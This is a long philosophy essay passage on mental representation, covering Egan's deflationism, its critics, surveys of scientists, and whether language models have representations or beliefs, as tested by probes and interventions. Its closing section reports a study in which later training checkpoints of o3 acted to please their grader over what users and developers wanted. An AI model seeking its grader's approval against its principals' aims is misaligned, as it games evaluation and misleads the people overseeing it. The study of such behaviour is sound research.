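Some tasks can be done well only by an agent whose internal state depends on what it observed earlier. Suppose a woman hears the weather forecast, spends the day in a windowless room, and then has to bet on whether it is raining. Rain follows a forecast of rain 80 percent of the time and a dry forecast 20 percent of the time, and the two forecasts are equally common. If both forecasts left her brain in the same state, she would have to bet the same way after either, and she would win only half the time instead of 80 percent. To do well, she must be in different states after different forecasts. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves general results of this kind for agents that do well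 on average, and adds that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its tasks never test.

### Extracting a model and using one

Nayebi's theorem shows that something in the woman must vary with the forecast. Degenaar and Myin can accept this, since they say that her past has changed her. A state that carries the forecast's effect to the evening could be a relay with a long delay.

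Richens and colleagues say they have shown that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, the complete set of choices it would make, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Part of the confusion comes from the term "world model", which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls "surprisingly ambiguous". Richens and colleagues use it to mean an accurate estimate of the probabilities, which can follow from an agent's choices without being anywhere inside the agent.

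Ned Block's lookup table illustrates the difference between acting as if one has a belief and having an inner representation of it. Imagine a robot with a table that lists the best action for every goal and every possible history. We could offer it bets on whether an elevator button will work, find the odds at which it stops accepting them, and infer that it gives the button a 70 percent chance of working. But the number 0.7 need not appear anywhere in the table, and no part of the table need be arranged like the building.

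A second robot might make the same choices by storing the number 0.7 once and calculating with it whenever a plan involves the elevator. If we changed the number to 0.2, this robot would take the stairs more often, leave earlier for appointments on the top floor, and stop relying on the elevator in plans for next week. To get the same result from the first robot, we would have to rewrite an enormous number of separate lines. The theorem applies to both robots, but only the second has an inner state that it uses as a model.

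No real agent could store such a table, which is a good reason to expect to find models in people, rats and capable machines. But this doesn't prove they have models, since more compact machinery might not be organized like a map either. To find out, researchers have to change an agent's inner states and see whether its plans change together, as the second robot's do. If they do, Chemero can still describe the agent with equations and never mention representation, but one of the quantities in those equations will affect the agent's plans just as a belief about the elevator would.

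## Whether scientific talk of representation is only a gloss

Engineers studying the robot that plans with a stored 0.7 would say that the number represents the elevator button's reliability. Frances Egan would agree that this is useful to say, but she denies that it helps explain what the robot does. In her view, the explanation consists of the number's causes and effects, and talk of representing is a gloss on it, meaning an informal characterization.

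In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan sums up her 2025 book in three claims.

- A state can represent something without standing in any special "representation relation" to it.
- A state does not have its content essentially. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
- People always ascribe content for some purpose. It helps them describe features of the mind that are not themselves about anything.

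Egan still thinks inner representations exist. She distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the physical state that has the causal effects, from its content, much as we can distinguish a printed word's ink from its meaning. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020), she compares vehicles to genes and says we should be realists about both.

### From adding to seeing edges

Egan's simplest example is a device that adds. Imagine two tanks of water that drain into a third. If they hold two liters and three liters, the third ends up with five. To describe the tanks as an adder, we need two mappings. The realization function groups physical states by what matters to how the device works, so that two liters of warm water and two liters of cold count as the same state. The interpretation function, *I*, assigns a number to each of these states. The device adds if, whenever states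 s₁ and s₂ cause state s₃,

I(s₃) = I(s₁) + I(s₂)

Egan calls these numbers mathematical content. She sees little point in asking whether the states really represent numbers, because the numbers are just a compact way to describe how some states cause others.

Under a different interpretation, the same tanks would be a multiplier. If *n* liters stand for 2ⁿ, the inputs are 4 and 8, and the output is 32. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, thinks Egan has not yet said how she would handle cases where it is indeterminate which function a system computes. If the function depends on what we want to explain, her view of computation may be less realist than she intends.

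Egan treats vision in the same way. According to David Marr's 1982 theory, an early stage of vision computes a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The function in effect blurs the image to remove noise, then measures how the steepness of the brightness changes from point to point. Here is a simplified version for a row of eight points that crosses from a dark surface to a bright one.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
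|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After smoothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

We smooth the row by adding half of each point's brightness to a quarter of each neighbor's. The output at each point is the sum of its two neighbors' smoothed values minus twice its own smoothed value. The output changes from positive to negative between points 4 and 5, where the brightness jumps.

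On Egan's view, a full account of how people see edges has these parts:

- **The function computed.** This is the mathematical function that takes brightness values to outputs.
- **The algorithm.** This consists of the steps and structures by which the visual system computes the function, and the neurons that carry them out.
- **The normal environment.** Sharp jumps in brightness usually occur at the edges of objects. Egan calls facts like this the ecological component.
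- **The gloss.** The state that occurs when the output changes sign represents an edge.

Egan uses the term "theory proper" for everything except the gloss, and she thinks the theory proper is enough to explain why people succeed in seeing where objects end. Their visual systems respond to sharp changes in brightness, which in our surroundings usually occur at edges.

The example also suggests why content might not be essential to a state. If an ear computed the same function over sounds, the corresponding state would have nothing to do with the edges of objects. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, replies that this begs the question, because the states in the eye and the ear may not be of the same kind if what a state is for helps determine its kind.

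### Accurate runs and mistakes

Suppose the shadow of a pole falls across a table. The brightness jumps at the shadow's border, and the visual system goes through the same steps as it would at the table's edge. Nothing has gone wrong causally, but if we say that the resulting state represents an edge, we can count it as mistaken here and accurate when a real edge causes it. If we said instead that it represents a jump in brightness, it would be accurate in both cases.

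Egan thinks theorists choose between such glosses according to what they want to explain. The gloss connects the mathematics with our ordinary idea of seeing as something we can get right or wrong. Content also helps theorists keep track of what happens at each stage, and it can stand in for a mechanism they have not yet worked out.

Bechtel objects that neuroscientists who study a rat's place cells are trying to discover what the cells represent, so content is the goal of their research. Egan answers that they want to know which conditions make the cells fire and how the firing affects the rat's behavior. Once they know this, in her view, saying that a cell "represents" a location adds nothing theoretically significant.

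A realist could reply that Egan has kept representation under another name, since her ecological component contains the same sort of correlations that give states their content on Shea's theory. Shea and Egan agree about most of the facts but disagree about whether these facts settle *which* content a state has. Egan thinks they do not, and uses the frog as an example. Orlandi objects that a state may represent something even if we cannot say exactly what, and that what it represents need not depend on our interests.

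Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, adds that if scientific explanations may refer only to causal processes, they must leave out our ordinary notion of representation. In that case, its absence from these explanations is not evidence that representation is less real than what they include.

### Choosing which correlations matter

A commenter on Egan's precis argued that she cannot keep interpretation out of the theory proper, because an inner state correlates with many things and a theorist must already have some idea of what the state is tracking to select the correlations that matter. Egan replied that the theorist starts with the capacity to be explained, looks for features of the environment that go with success, and tests hypotheses about them. The commenter answered that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" is already an interpretation,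 since one could describe the same processes in purely chemical terms. Egan agreed that theorists describe what they are trying to explain in intentional terms, as knowing or recognizing things, but denied that this makes their explanation intentional.

Egan is right about this. Someone who asks why the sun rises can be told that the earth turns and the sun does not rise at all. Egan concedes that explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic, so our interests affect what goes into the theory proper as well as the gloss. But although our interests affect which facts a theorist looks for, they don't affect whether the theorist finds them.

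Mace and Roskies make a related objection in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. They argue that if scientists need content to find vehicles, Egan cannot be a realist about vehicles and leave content outside the theory. The brain is full of signals, and none is labelled as a vehicle, so experimenters look for activity that correlates with, say, the onset of a cue, and provisionally treat it as representing the cue. They may later decide that the timing of a cell's spikes matters rather than their rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells.

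Egan could describe every step of this search in terms of correlations and effects, as she does for place cells. Even Mace and Roskies accept that a complete theory might be purely causal. But because theories of the brain are far from complete, Egan's account of what belongs in them is partly a prediction, though she presents it as a description of what scientists do now.

### Neander's objection

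In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, which grew out of a reply to a talk Egan gave in 2015, Neander doubts that content pragmatism is a distinct position. She describes the content pragmatist as someone who thinks that content is not real but that scientists should ascribe it when doing so suits their explanatory aims. Content pragmatists hope to avoid eliminativism about content, the naturalists' project of explaining it, and dualism, which treats content as a basic feature of the world. Neander argues that they end up accepting one of the three.

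A scientist's aims have content, since an aim to explain vision is about vision. If the pragmatist relies on such aims to say which ascriptions of content are appropriate, but cannot explain the content of the aims themselves, she seems to treat that content as basic, as a dualist does. Neander then asks whether ascribing content will still be useful in the long run, all things considered. If it will not, the pragmatist is an eliminativist who accepts such ascriptions for now. If it will, content seems to be real, and she should join the naturalists.

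The pragmatist might reply that content cannot be real because it varies with our explanatory aims. An ecologist may say that a toad's inner state represents prey, while a vision scientist says it represents something with a wormlike shape and motion. Neander answers that the ecologist needs the concept of prey to explain the toad's place in its environment, but need not suppose that the toad represents anything *as* prey. To find out what the toad's states represent, we should look at explanations of its own abilities, such as how it sees.

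Egan replied that her account covers only the content that cognitive scientists ascribe, not content's real nature. She added that such ascriptions will remain essential as long as we see ourselves as rational creatures who solve problems and sometimes make mistakes. Neander said that on this reading she was no longer sure how much they disagreed, but that Egan's view was then not an alternative to the other three.

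Egan's book extends the account to everyday beliefs, which makes it harder to limit the account in this way. As Orlandi explains, Egan compares ascribing a belief to saying that an object has a temperature of 20°C. The number locates a physical property on a scale, but the property is not numerical. Similarly, the sentence "it is raining" specifies a state of a person without being written inside her. If the same is true of scientists' aims, the content of those aims is also a gloss that somebody ascribes for a purpose, and we can ask what gives *that* purpose its content. Egan could stop the regress by explaining in causal terms what it is for a gloss to serve a purpose, but this would be a large part of what naturalists have been trying to do.

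### Fictional maps and sprayed electrons

A fictionalist about neural representations says that they do not exist but that scientists should go on talking about them, much as mental fictionalists recommend for beliefs. Sprevak (2013), in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations*, finds the view attractive because it seems to avoid the problem of naturalizing content without giving up useful talk. But he argues that it does not avoid the problem, and that fictional representations cannot provide the explanations that cognitive science needs. The first objection is plausible because pretending itself seems to require content, as critics of mental fictionalism point out. The second is plausible because a map in a rat's brain cannot guide the rat to food if the map does not exist.

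Egan avoids the explanatory problem by holding that vehicles are real and do the guiding, but she accepts that their content causes nothing. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that deflationists like Egan, by accepting this, remove the main reason for positing representations.

Nanay (2019), in *Entity Realism About Mental Representations*, argues that we can know mental representations exist without knowing which theory of them is correct. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who thought physicists had good reason to believe in electrons because they could use them as tools, for example by spraying them onto a metal ball to change its charge, even though their theories about electrons might be wrong. Nanay thinks we should likewise accept an inner representation if changing it directly changes behavior and we cannot explain the change as mere processing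 of sensory input.

One of Nanay's examples concerns matchboxes. In Britain, a Swan Vestas box is 25 percent larger than a Scottish Bluebell box. When experimenters enlarged a Bluebell box to the size of a Swan Vestas box, people reached for it with a narrower grip than they used for a real Swan Vestas box. Their familiarity with the brand affected their grip. Nanay admits that opponents of representation might explain this effect as the result of past learning.

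Nanay thinks another case is harder for those who reject representations. You look at a cup and close your eyes, and a friend tells you she has moved it ten centimeters to the left. You can still pick it up fairly well. To do so, you have to combine where the cup was relative to your body with what your friend said. Nanay sees no way to explain this without representations.

Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies that nobody in Nanay's experiments manipulates a representation. The experimenters change something outside the person, and Nanay infers that a representation has changed. In 1990, other experimenters intervened in the brain itself by electrically stimulating monkeys' neurons that respond to motion in a particular direction, and the monkeys moved their eyes in that direction more often. But someone who denies representations can accept that stimulating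 neurons moves the eyes. To say that the neurons represent motion, we need a theory of what makes something a representation, which Nanay wanted to avoid.

Drayson is right that Nanay's argument depends on theory, but the cup example is still good evidence. You reach for the cup in a place where you have never seen it, so something in you seems to stand in for its new position. Egan could accept this and say that Nanay has found a vehicle. Nanay warns that his argument does not show whether there are beliefs.

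### What scientists call a representation

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, used a survey to test how researchers apply the word "representation". They sent 14,338 recruitment emails and advertised online, and 736 people completed the survey. They analyzed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers from this group. The overwhelming majority in each field said that cognition involves representations.

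The participants read short descriptions of experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures, such as pictures of faces. They then rated six claims on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"): that this part of the brain represents the picture, is about it, identifies it, responds to it, processes it, and carries information about it. Favela and Machery varied the descriptions to see what changed the ratings.

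| What the description varied or added | Effect on scientists' use of "represents" |
|---|---|
| Whether a single neuron or a whole brain area responded | Almost none |
| Whether the area responded only to faces or also to houses | Psychologists agreed more if it responded only to faces; no significant effect for neuroscientists |
| Whether the area was part of a larger network for recognizing faces | No significant effect |
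| An area that responds to faces responded once to a house | Scientists tended to deny that it misrepresented the house |

Neuroscientists and psychologists readily agreed that the brain responded to the stimulus, processed it and carried information about it. But on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented the stimulus. Their answers clustered around that average rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement.

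Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation seems imprecise and that scientists should either reform it or drop it. They do not choose between these options, though they expect most researchers to prefer reform. Reformers would have to specify how a representation depends on what it represents, how the brain uses it, and how it differs from a natural sign, such as smoke, which cannot misrepresent a fire. Scientists who dropped the concept could describe the brain in the causal and informational terms that the participants already accepted. In their 2022 preprint, *The Untenable Status Quo*, Favela and Machery put the criticism more strongly, writing that researchers appear to use the concept in "unclear and confused ways".

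Andrew Richmond, in a 2023 commentary on *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, praises the experiments but thinks the conclusion rests on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. Another, simpler reason for caution is that the neuroscientists may have wanted to know more about the cells, just as a doctor who knows what pneumonia is may be unsure whether a patient has it after reading one paragraph about him.

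Egan might welcome the scientists' preference for causal terms, since she thinks the theory proper is causal. But she also thinks scientists ascribe content partly to distinguish accurate runs from mistakes, and most were unwilling to ascribe content in this way when the face area responded to a house. Perhaps they saw no mistake to explain, because a single stray response doesn't necessarily lead anyone to take a house for a face.

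The survey gives scientists some reason to use the word "representation" more carefully, and perhaps less often, but no reason to think that representations don't exist, because people can be unsure how to apply a word even to things that exist.

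## Whether language models have representations or beliefs

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) points out that machine learning researchers often use "representation" to mean only a pattern of activity that correlates with something in a network's input. By that standard, a gun's firing pin represents the trigger, because the pin moves when the trigger is pulled. We therefore need to ask whether anything in a language model meets a stricter standard.

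A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. After "To be or not to", for example, it should give "be" a high probability. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer, so that the list for "it" can include information from an earlier noun. These numbers, called activations, last only while the model is processing the text. The weights, which determine how the network revises the activations, stay fixed after training. Engineers first train the network to predict trillions of words of existing text, then to give answers that people rate as helpful and accurate. To write a reply, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

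Such a model might have representations but no beliefs, if all its representations were like the one that guides the woman's hand to her umbrella. On Dennett's view, by contrast, it could have beliefs whatever was inside it.

### A board the model never saw

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. The model, Othello-GPT, never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to give legal moves high probabilities. Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time.

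This does not yet show that the model keeps track of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that the activations might merely record the moves so far, and that a probe that had learned the rules could work out the board from those. To rule this out, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that a probe would read a black square as white, without changing the list of moves. The model then tended to predict moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that board. This intervention shows that the model uses the information that a probe can find in its activations.

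The experiment also partly meets Ramsey's demand that a representation do its job by standing for something. Whether a move in Othello is legal depends on all the discs along a line, so the altered state had to work together with the model's states for other squares, much as a redrawn street on a map works with the rest of the map.

Researchers who examined Othello-GPT more closely in 2024 found that it works out the board using a large collection of local rules rather than a single, compact procedure. Some of the rules conflict, but their combined result is usually right. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that the model uses its internal board to play out future moves.

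### Directions of truth

Other researchers have looked for a state that marks sentences as true. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with over 80 percent accuracy on a set of common facts. Their sentences contained no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, report that when they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, about the same as guessing.

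Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had more success by looking for a direction in activation space that separates true sentences from false ones. Shifting the activations along this direction changed whether the model classified a sentence as true. But the direction was not quite the same for affirmative and negated sentences about cities. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a later proposal by Bürger and colleagues that there are two directions, a general one and one that reverses when a sentence contains a negation. Some made-up numbers show how this would mislead a probe.

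| Sentence | General direction | Reversing direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +2 | +1 |

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can classify them all correctly by labeling a sentence true when its total is positive, but it will get every negated sentence wrong. Using only the general direction, a probe gets all four cases right.

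Even a probe that handles negation may not be detecting truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that in any practical set of test sentences, the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online and to match what most Westerners believe. Slocum and colleagues' probe, which could not distinguish the most plausible implanted falsehoods from truths, may have been detecting something closer to what the model had learned to treat as true.

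### Larger models

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, arrived at particular answers by replacing parts of it with imitations that are easier to interpret. Before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, states connected with possible rhyme words became active. It answered some questions by combining separately stored facts. The same states were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. Also in 2025, Wu and colleagues trained a network on short programs in which one variable may refer to another. By intervening on the network, they showed that it had learned a method for following these references that worked whatever the variables and values were.

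The strongest evidence on the other side also comes from studying models' internal workings. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that language models can have a general mechanism for judging syllogisms, but that what a model has learned about the subject can override it, so an argument's validity counts for less if its conclusion is unbelievable. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text does not reliably show what happens inside them. Models have sometimes done better after training on written reasoning that was invalid or even nonsensical.

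People also judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusions, so Kim and colleagues' result doesn't show that models lack representations. It does suggest that a model may contain many representations without combining them into one consistent picture. (The theorem about general agents doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves open how an agent stores what it knows.)

### Testing the theories of representation

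Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the conditions set by all the main naturalistic theories of representation. Probes show that their states carry information, and interventions show that these states have effects. Fodor also required representations to interact in the way thoughts do when people reason. Among other evidence for this, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a small network that learned to add as we do on a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. At first it memorized its examples. Later it placed numbers around a circle and added them by moving along it, and it could then solve sums it had not seen.

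For structural theories, Goldstein and Levinstein use an experiment on color. Researchers gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, a few examples that matched names of reds to amounts of red, green and blue light. It could then do the same for names of blues, which suggests that its states for colors are related to one another somewhat as the colors are. For teleological theories, Goldstein and Levinstein compare training, which preserves weights that reduce errors, with natural selection, which preserves traits that help animals survive. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while changes to the weights are not.

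The comparison is good, but it raises the same problem as the frog. Training on text preserves whatever helps to predict the next word, so a state connected with rain might have the function of tracking the word "rain" and its usual neighbors rather than the weather. Mollo and Millière have replied that the later stage of training rewards factual accuracy, and so selects for states that track the world. As with the frog, theories may disagree about what the state represents without any of them implying that it represents nothing.

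We can also check whether a model's mistakes come from its representations. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are". Suppose it continues with "is", and a probe of its internal state classifies the subject as singular. If changing only that state to plural makes the model write "are", we have some evidence, on Millière and Buckner's account, that it had misrepresented the subject. This is the same modest kind of inaccuracy we saw in Sperry's frogs with rotated eyes.

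Goldstein and Levinstein admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may slightly meet some of their conditions, but they think language models meet them much more fully. They are less sure that models have beliefs, because they think beliefs also require stable dispositions to act. Programs built on language models now break a software project into steps, write the code, test it and change the plan when something fails. But users set the goals, a program often starts each session with no memory of the last, and a small change in the wording of a request can change what the program does.

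### Four criteria and an umbrella

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a state inside a model is like a belief. One could apply these criteria, for example, to a state that a probe classifies as "true" when the model processes the sentence "Umbrellas help keep people dry".

- **Accuracy.** The same probe should usually give the right verdict on other plain facts that the model has had every chance to learn.
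- **Coherence.** It should read "Umbrellas do not help keep people dry" as false, and a paraphrase of the original sentence as true. If it reads "Paris is in France" as true, it should also read "Paris is in France and umbrellas help keep people dry" as true.
- **Uniformity.** It should work for sentences about cities and numbers as well as umbrellas, without anyone having to train a new probe for each subject.
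- **Use.** The state should help to determine what the model writes.

To test the last criterion, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling the model that it is leaving the house in the rain, does not want to get wet, and can bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It picks the umbrella. We then push the state toward "false" and ask again. If the model picks the newspaper, because that gives some protection, the state was guiding its choice. If it picks the apple or writes nonsense, we suspect that we have merely damaged it.

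A state can meet these criteria to different degrees, and in 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein knew of none that clearly met all four. Two of the criteria, accuracy and uniformity, have as much to do with measuring beliefs as with having them. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that a model might keep track of the truth differently for each subject, and would then in some sense have beliefs, though no single probe could find them. They also require accuracy instead of reasonableness partly because accuracy is easier to test. A person whose teachers have lied to her all her life still has plenty of beliefs, most of them reasonable but false. A model that failed on accuracy or uniformity might therefore still have beliefs, but it is hard to see how a state that failed on use could be a belief.

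### One number behind sixteen answers

Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because they thought the models' behavior was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. Two years later, Smolin and Wilder tried to measure beliefs from behavior alone in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's profile, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown fact was whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and had to predict which of two conditions would produce the higher average.

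Smolin and Wilder gave the model sixteen separate prompts about each case. In three, they asked it how likely the unknown fact was, to be answered as a number, as one of five ranges, or in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other thirteen, they asked it for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these included no rule for deciding, and the other twelve used four rules, each in three equivalent forms.

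| Screen if the probability of disease is at least | Bet on disease, losing 1 point if there is none | Cost of missing a sick patient |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 points | 2 times the cost of screening a healthy one |
| 20% | Win 4 points | 4 times |
| 10% | Win 9 points | 9 times |
| 5% | Win 19 points | 19 times |

The forms are arithmetically equivalent. If the probability of disease is *p* and the bet pays *r* points, the bet is worth taking when *rp* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1).

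Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one number, *z*, lies behind all sixteen of a model's answers about a case. They interpret *z*, which is between 0 and 1, as the model's degree of belief. The probabilities it states should scatter around *z*, and the chance *P* that it says yes to decision *j* should rise with *z*:

log [P / (1 − P)] = αⱼ + βⱼ log [z / (1 − z)], with βⱼ > 0

They estimated α and β from one set of cases. Together these determine the value of *z* at which the model is as likely to answer yes as no, and β also determines how sharply its answer depends on *z*. Suppose that value is 0.2. If β is 4, the model answers yes 90 percent of the time when *z* is 0.3 and 4 percent of the time when *z* is 0.1. If β is 1, it answers yes 63 and 31 percent of the time, so *z* is much less useful for predicting the answer.

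They tested the assumption on new cases by working out *z* from some of a model's answers and using it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. The less capable models were much harder to predict. Using two numbers for each case instead of one made almost no difference.

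Smolin and Wilder also tested the formula in new settings by estimating it from two forms of a rule, or from two domains, and applying it to the third. It still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the best models' decisions. For these models, a single stated probability was over 90 percent as useful for prediction as all the other answers together. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to say yes when the decision was presented as a bet, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

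Smolin and Wilder also tried to determine whose beliefs these were. They had each of two models write five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases in a domain, and asked the model five times for a probability after each piece. Differences in the reasoning typically accounted for about half the variation in a model's answers to a single case. Two runs of the same model can therefore form different beliefs about the same case.

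One number that stands in for sixteen answers is a real pattern by Dennett's test, and he would presumably call it a belief. Smolin and Wilder, more cautiously, say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They take no position on whether a belief must be a particular kind of inner state, and they warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence as people do. Their results concern single decisions, not long projects.

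There are two further reasons for caution. The instructions usually specified the model's goal, so the study reveals less about whether models have desires of their own. Each prompt also required the model to reason before answering, so it could have worked out the probability afresh each time. A doctor who reads a stranger's chart also forms her opinion on the spot, and we readily call it a belief. But if she forgot it a minute later and had to start again for every question, we might say she had a consistent way of forming opinions rather than a belief.

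### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that research on a model's mind should start from its behavior in varied circumstances. Their main objection to probes is that a probe cannot distinguish belief from what Michael Bratman calls acceptance. To accept a claim is to rely on it in deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. A hiker who thinks a rope bridge would probably hold may still accept that it is unsafe and take the long way round. If a bear were chasing him, he would cross. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief is supposed to depend on the evidence. An accurate, coherent, uniform and useful state could be either, so the only way to tell is to vary the stakes and the evidence and see what changes.

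They borrow an argument from a critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues (2017). Nobody who studied an ostrich feather on its own would discover that birds can fly. A more practical example is weakly electric fish, which adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming one another's signals. Experimenters had studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. Researchers had to watch the fish catch prey to realize that prey produce narrower signals. When they tried those signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

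Smolin and Wilder's study is a partial test of the kind Friedman and Duede want. Suppose a model more readily *accepted* that a patient was ill when missing an illness would do more harm. If its instructions treated a missed case as nineteen times as bad as a needless screening, it would count that harm twice and screen people whose chance of disease was well below 5 percent, the cutoff that ratio implies. The strongest model's cutoffs stayed fairly close to those in its instructions, which looks more like belief than acceptance. But the stakes were only described in a prompt, and a model may behave differently when it can do real damage.

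Researchers who look at behavior first can still study a model's internals. Friedman and Duede think that internal methods can be useful once we know what to look for, and Herrmann and Levinstein's test of use already involves watching what a model does. The two approaches would work best together. For example, researchers could raise the stakes of a decision and check whether the state a probe reads as "true" changes along with the decision.

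### Reasons to doubt that models believe anything

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2024), Murray Shanahan warned against taking words such as "knows" and "believes" too literally when applied to language models. Herrmann and Levinstein quote an earlier version, in which he says that a "bare-bones" model doesn't really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution favored people who left descendants, and people came to keep track of the truth along the way. Their reply is correct, but Shanahan's warning is still useful because a model can write "I believe it will rain" just because that sentence often follows the preceding words. The sentence alone is therefore poor evidence of a belief.

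Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a speaker's intentions determine what her words mean and that language models have no suitable intentions. Suppose Sita mistakes an object for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. What she said still seems false, so it must have been about the animal, and only her intention could have given it that meaning. They think the point applies to unambiguous words too, because any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages, and a speaker's intentions determine which one she is using. If a model has no intentions, nothing determines what its words mean, although readers can still learn from them.

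Even if this is right, it does not show that models have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein compare a model to someone who knows no French but reads French sentences aloud. We may doubt that she means anything by them without doubting that she has a mind. The claim that models lack intentions is also a claim about their psychology, and the evidence on it is mixed. When Claude planned to end a line with one rhyme word, another possible word kept influencing what it wrote. Williams takes this as a sign that the model lacked the commitment to its plan that someone with an intention would have. Friedman and Duede answer that sensible people also keep a backup plan in mind.

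Another objection rests on the norms of belief. Grace Helton argues that believers are obliged to give up a belief when the evidence against it is strong, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't. A believer must therefore be able to change her mind, but a language model's weights stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still adjust to new information during a conversation. They concede that this may support only short-lived beliefs, held in the activations, and that the information stored in the weights might not count as belief. A defender of Helton could object more strongly that even a thermostat adjusts to new information without being obliged to. But the same argument would deny beliefs to dogs and babies, who aren't obliged to follow the evidence either.

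### Debunking and its limits

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply to two general arguments that models have no minds. One is based on their failures. If a model solves a puzzle but fails when someone changes a detail, perhaps it never understood the puzzle. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that this can be good evidence, but a failure may have another cause. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few large tokens and not as letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make odd mistakes too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though they know that it was Noah.

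The other kind of argument starts from how models work or how engineers train them. Its proponents argue that a model only multiplies matrices or predicts the next word, so we needn't suppose that it believes anything. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that such an explanation counts against beliefs only if it competes with explanations that appeal to beliefs, and explaining what a person does in terms of neurons doesn't obviously compete with explaining it in terms of beliefs. We also can't use the fact that a model predicts the next word to work out which answer it will give, since that fact is compatible with any answer. Eliminativists such as Churchland would reject the comparison with people, because they think neuroscience does compete with folk psychology. But they can't use the original argument to show that models lack something people have.

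Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may cautiously ascribe beliefs to models, though not consciousness, if we understand belief in an undemanding way. They say that eliminativism about the everyday concept might be justified if debunking arguments succeeded in every case. The weakest part of their case is that they treat people's readiness to ascribe beliefs to models as evidence about what the concept of belief covers. People once ascribed anger to the wind, and, as Shevlin (2026) notes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, companies design chatbots to seem human. Smolin and Wilder's predictions are much better evidence than users' impressions.

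### What a model thinks its grader wants

Some findings about models seem hard to state without ascribing beliefs to them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested whether a common kind of training teaches models to please whatever grades them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training from different stages of one training run, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions acted more in line with what the grader wanted.

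We could restate this by saying that after similar lessons, later versions more often acted in the way the lessons had connected with the word "grader". That is true and would help us predict a repetition of the experiment, but it leaves out why the experiment tests whether a model wants to please. If a model is trying to get high scores, changing what it takes the grader to want should change what it does, however the researchers describe the grader and whatever the task. An eliminativist who keeps representations can express this in terms of how the model represents the grader. Someone who also rejects content has no obvious way to say what the different wordings and tasks have in common.

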